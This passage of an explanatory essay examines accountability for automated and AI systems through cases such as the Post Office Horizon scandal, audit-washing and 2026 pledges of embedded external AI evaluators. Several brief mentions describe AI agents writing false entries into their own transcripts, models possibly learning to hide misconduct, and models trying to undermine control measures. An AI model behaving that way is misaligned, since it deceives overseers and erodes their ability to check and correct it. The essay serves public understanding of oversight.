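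The city mostly relied on complaints to enforce the law, but candidates can hardly complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one that didn't comply, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

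The law produced some published audits that wouldn't otherwise exist. But it left employers to decide whether they needed an audit, and then to choose and pay the auditor.

### The Post Office and its computer

The British Post Office used its own system's records to prosecute people. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches as small businesses, had to cover any shortfall it showed. Faults in Horizon made it show shortfalls that didn't exist. Courts convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon's data, many of them in private prosecutions by the Post Office.

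Horizon kept detailed records of what happened at each counter, but Fujitsu held them. The Post Office had to request them, and often didn't. A subpostmaster saw only the figures on her branch's terminal and couldn't check whether a fault, or a Fujitsu engineer with remote access, had changed the accounts. In 2007 Lee Castleton, who couldn't afford a lawyer, lost a High Court case over a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

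English law made this worse. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament dropped the requirement because it seemed impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. Subpostmasters could get that evidence only from the organisations accusing them.

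It took a group lawsuit by 555 claimants to establish, in the High Court in December 2019, that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in large numbers in 2021, and in 2024 parliament quashed most of the rest by law.

The public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. It concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept up the fiction that Horizon's data were always accurate.

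In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly. A sensible rule might require anyone relying on a computer's record to disclose the computer's known faults and the underlying log. Requiring the prosecution to prove that every computer is sound would be hard to apply, because so much evidence now comes from phones and cameras. But the presumption is even less safe for AI agents than it was for Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. An agent can produce a wrong answer with no bug in the code, and some agents have written false entries into their own transcripts.

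### Can an audit become a cover?

The Post Office also had auditors, who visited branches and counted the cash. They checked their counts against Horizon's figures and assumed those figures were correct, so when Horizon showed a false shortfall, even a careful audit confirmed it.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that audits had spread through British public life partly because they gave comfort, whether or not they found much. An organisation that expects an audit creates things that are easy to audit, such as written procedures and targets, and the auditor then checks these instead of the work itself. Verma and colleagues quote his description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". The benefits office could pass the ombudsman's audit by writing a fairness policy, appointing a fairness officer and recording that staff had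 read the policy, even if nobody looked at a refused claim.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a weak AI audit can be worse than none, because the company gets credit for it and the public stops looking. In American privacy cases, for example, regulators often require a company to get an outside assessment, which measures the company against its own goals rather than an external standard. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period.

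Honest auditors can also be ineffective. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their final report, in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The head of one campaign group, quoted by the German Marshall Fund, called the report "a road map without a vehicle". Facebook promised to adopt more of the report's proposals but not all, and it was not obliged to adopt any.

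Defenders of auditing can reply that financial audits once faced the same criticism, and that legislation improved them. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so it risked losing a lot of income if it challenged Enron's accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and puts each company's independent directors in charge of hiring its auditor. It also created a regulator to inspect the auditors.

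A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence that independence matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system on a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that auditors under the old system put 7 per cent of factories above the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

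So the ritual isn't inevitable, but pollution auditors had a number to measure and a legal limit to compare it with, and AI auditors often have neither. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make sure that people can learn much from a test about how a model behaves outside the test setting. Independence also doesn't guarantee that auditors will find problems, since external audit found only about 2 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's survey.

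### Who can be punished?

When an audit finds that an official hid a fault, an inquiry can question her under oath, her employer can dismiss her, and a court may imprison her. An ombudsman can put the same question to an AI benefits agent 10,000 times, but the agent can't be punished with loss of pay or imprisonment.

Punishment is partly meant to deter other people. In the simplest model, a person who cares only about the outcome for herself will obey a rule if:

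*p × L > G*

Here *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* is the loss she suffers if punished, and *G* is what she gains by breaking the rule. If only a third of frauds come to light, as the Andersen study estimated, the loss has to be more than three times the gain to deter her. A model has nothing that corresponds to *L*. Its developer can train it to behave differently, but that training may teach it to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it.

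Human institutions can punish officials for wrongdoing, but they often do not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two Robodebt officials had acted corruptly but referred neither for prosecution. By the time the Horizon inquiry published its first volume, more than 25 years after the system was introduced, no one at the Post Office or Fujitsu had been convicted over the scandal.

The people who build, buy and run an AI system can still be punished, but blame may fall on whoever was nearest to a failure, even if that person had little power to prevent it. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and a nearby human can protect a technology and its makers by absorbing the blame.

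In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to notice what its software missed, but she wasn't watching the road. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

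The same could happen at the benefits office. The log includes the name of the supervisor who confirmed the refusal on 3 April, but probably not the name of whoever decided that her summary needn't mention that a delivery date was missing. An ombudsman who follows the log will reach the supervisor first, and so should also ask who designed the screen and how many refusals the supervisor had to confirm that day.

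### Who can put it right?

Software is much easier to correct than to punish. One change to the benefits office's program would end the 28-day fault, while fifty clerks would all need retraining. But the owner has to choose to make the change. Obermeyer and colleagues could repair the hospital algorithm because its manufacturer cooperated. Toeslagen removed the citizenship indicator from its model only when the indicator stopped being useful. Auditors without legal powers depend on embarrassing the owner, and a little-known company or a police force with a monopoly may be able to withstand a lot of embarrassment.

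Changing the software also doesn't help people it has already harmed. The office has to reopen their claims, which the Dutch government has spent years doing.

### Duties already in force

The European Commission now has the strongest right of access to advanced AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots and agents. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

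Claimants, journalists and national ombudsmen don't have these powers. The powers also cover the model rather than how an office uses it. The Act's logging duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

American law is patchier. New York City's hiring law is in force, and Illinois has passed an AI audit law. California has moved to create a registry of AI auditors, though a registry doesn't by itself entitle anyone to inspect a system. California also requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face didn't count, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

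### What the companies have promised

The rest is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord was a sign that the government would not regulate the companies for now.

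Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more in September, after the summer's incidents. Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full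 text.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

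This is more access than outsiders usually get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying assessors will receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code and training data. Apollo can also tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected its work. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

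Outside assessors still have less access than an employee would. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo's team may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

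The rule on conversations is probably the most damaging, given how many frauds come to light through employees. An employee who wants to report a fault quietly is unlikely to do so if the person she tells must first inform her employer. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access and, since Altman had already promised it, had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

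According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They mostly test models and the tools that monitor them. They probably would not cover a staff decision like the one in June to let the ExploitGym test continue.

OpenAI also chose its assessors, much as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases the company can also approve individual team members. An assessor that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

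Also in November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI can set its assessors' terms of work, but if the lawsuit goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask a court to make the company hand over documents and its staff answer questions under oath.
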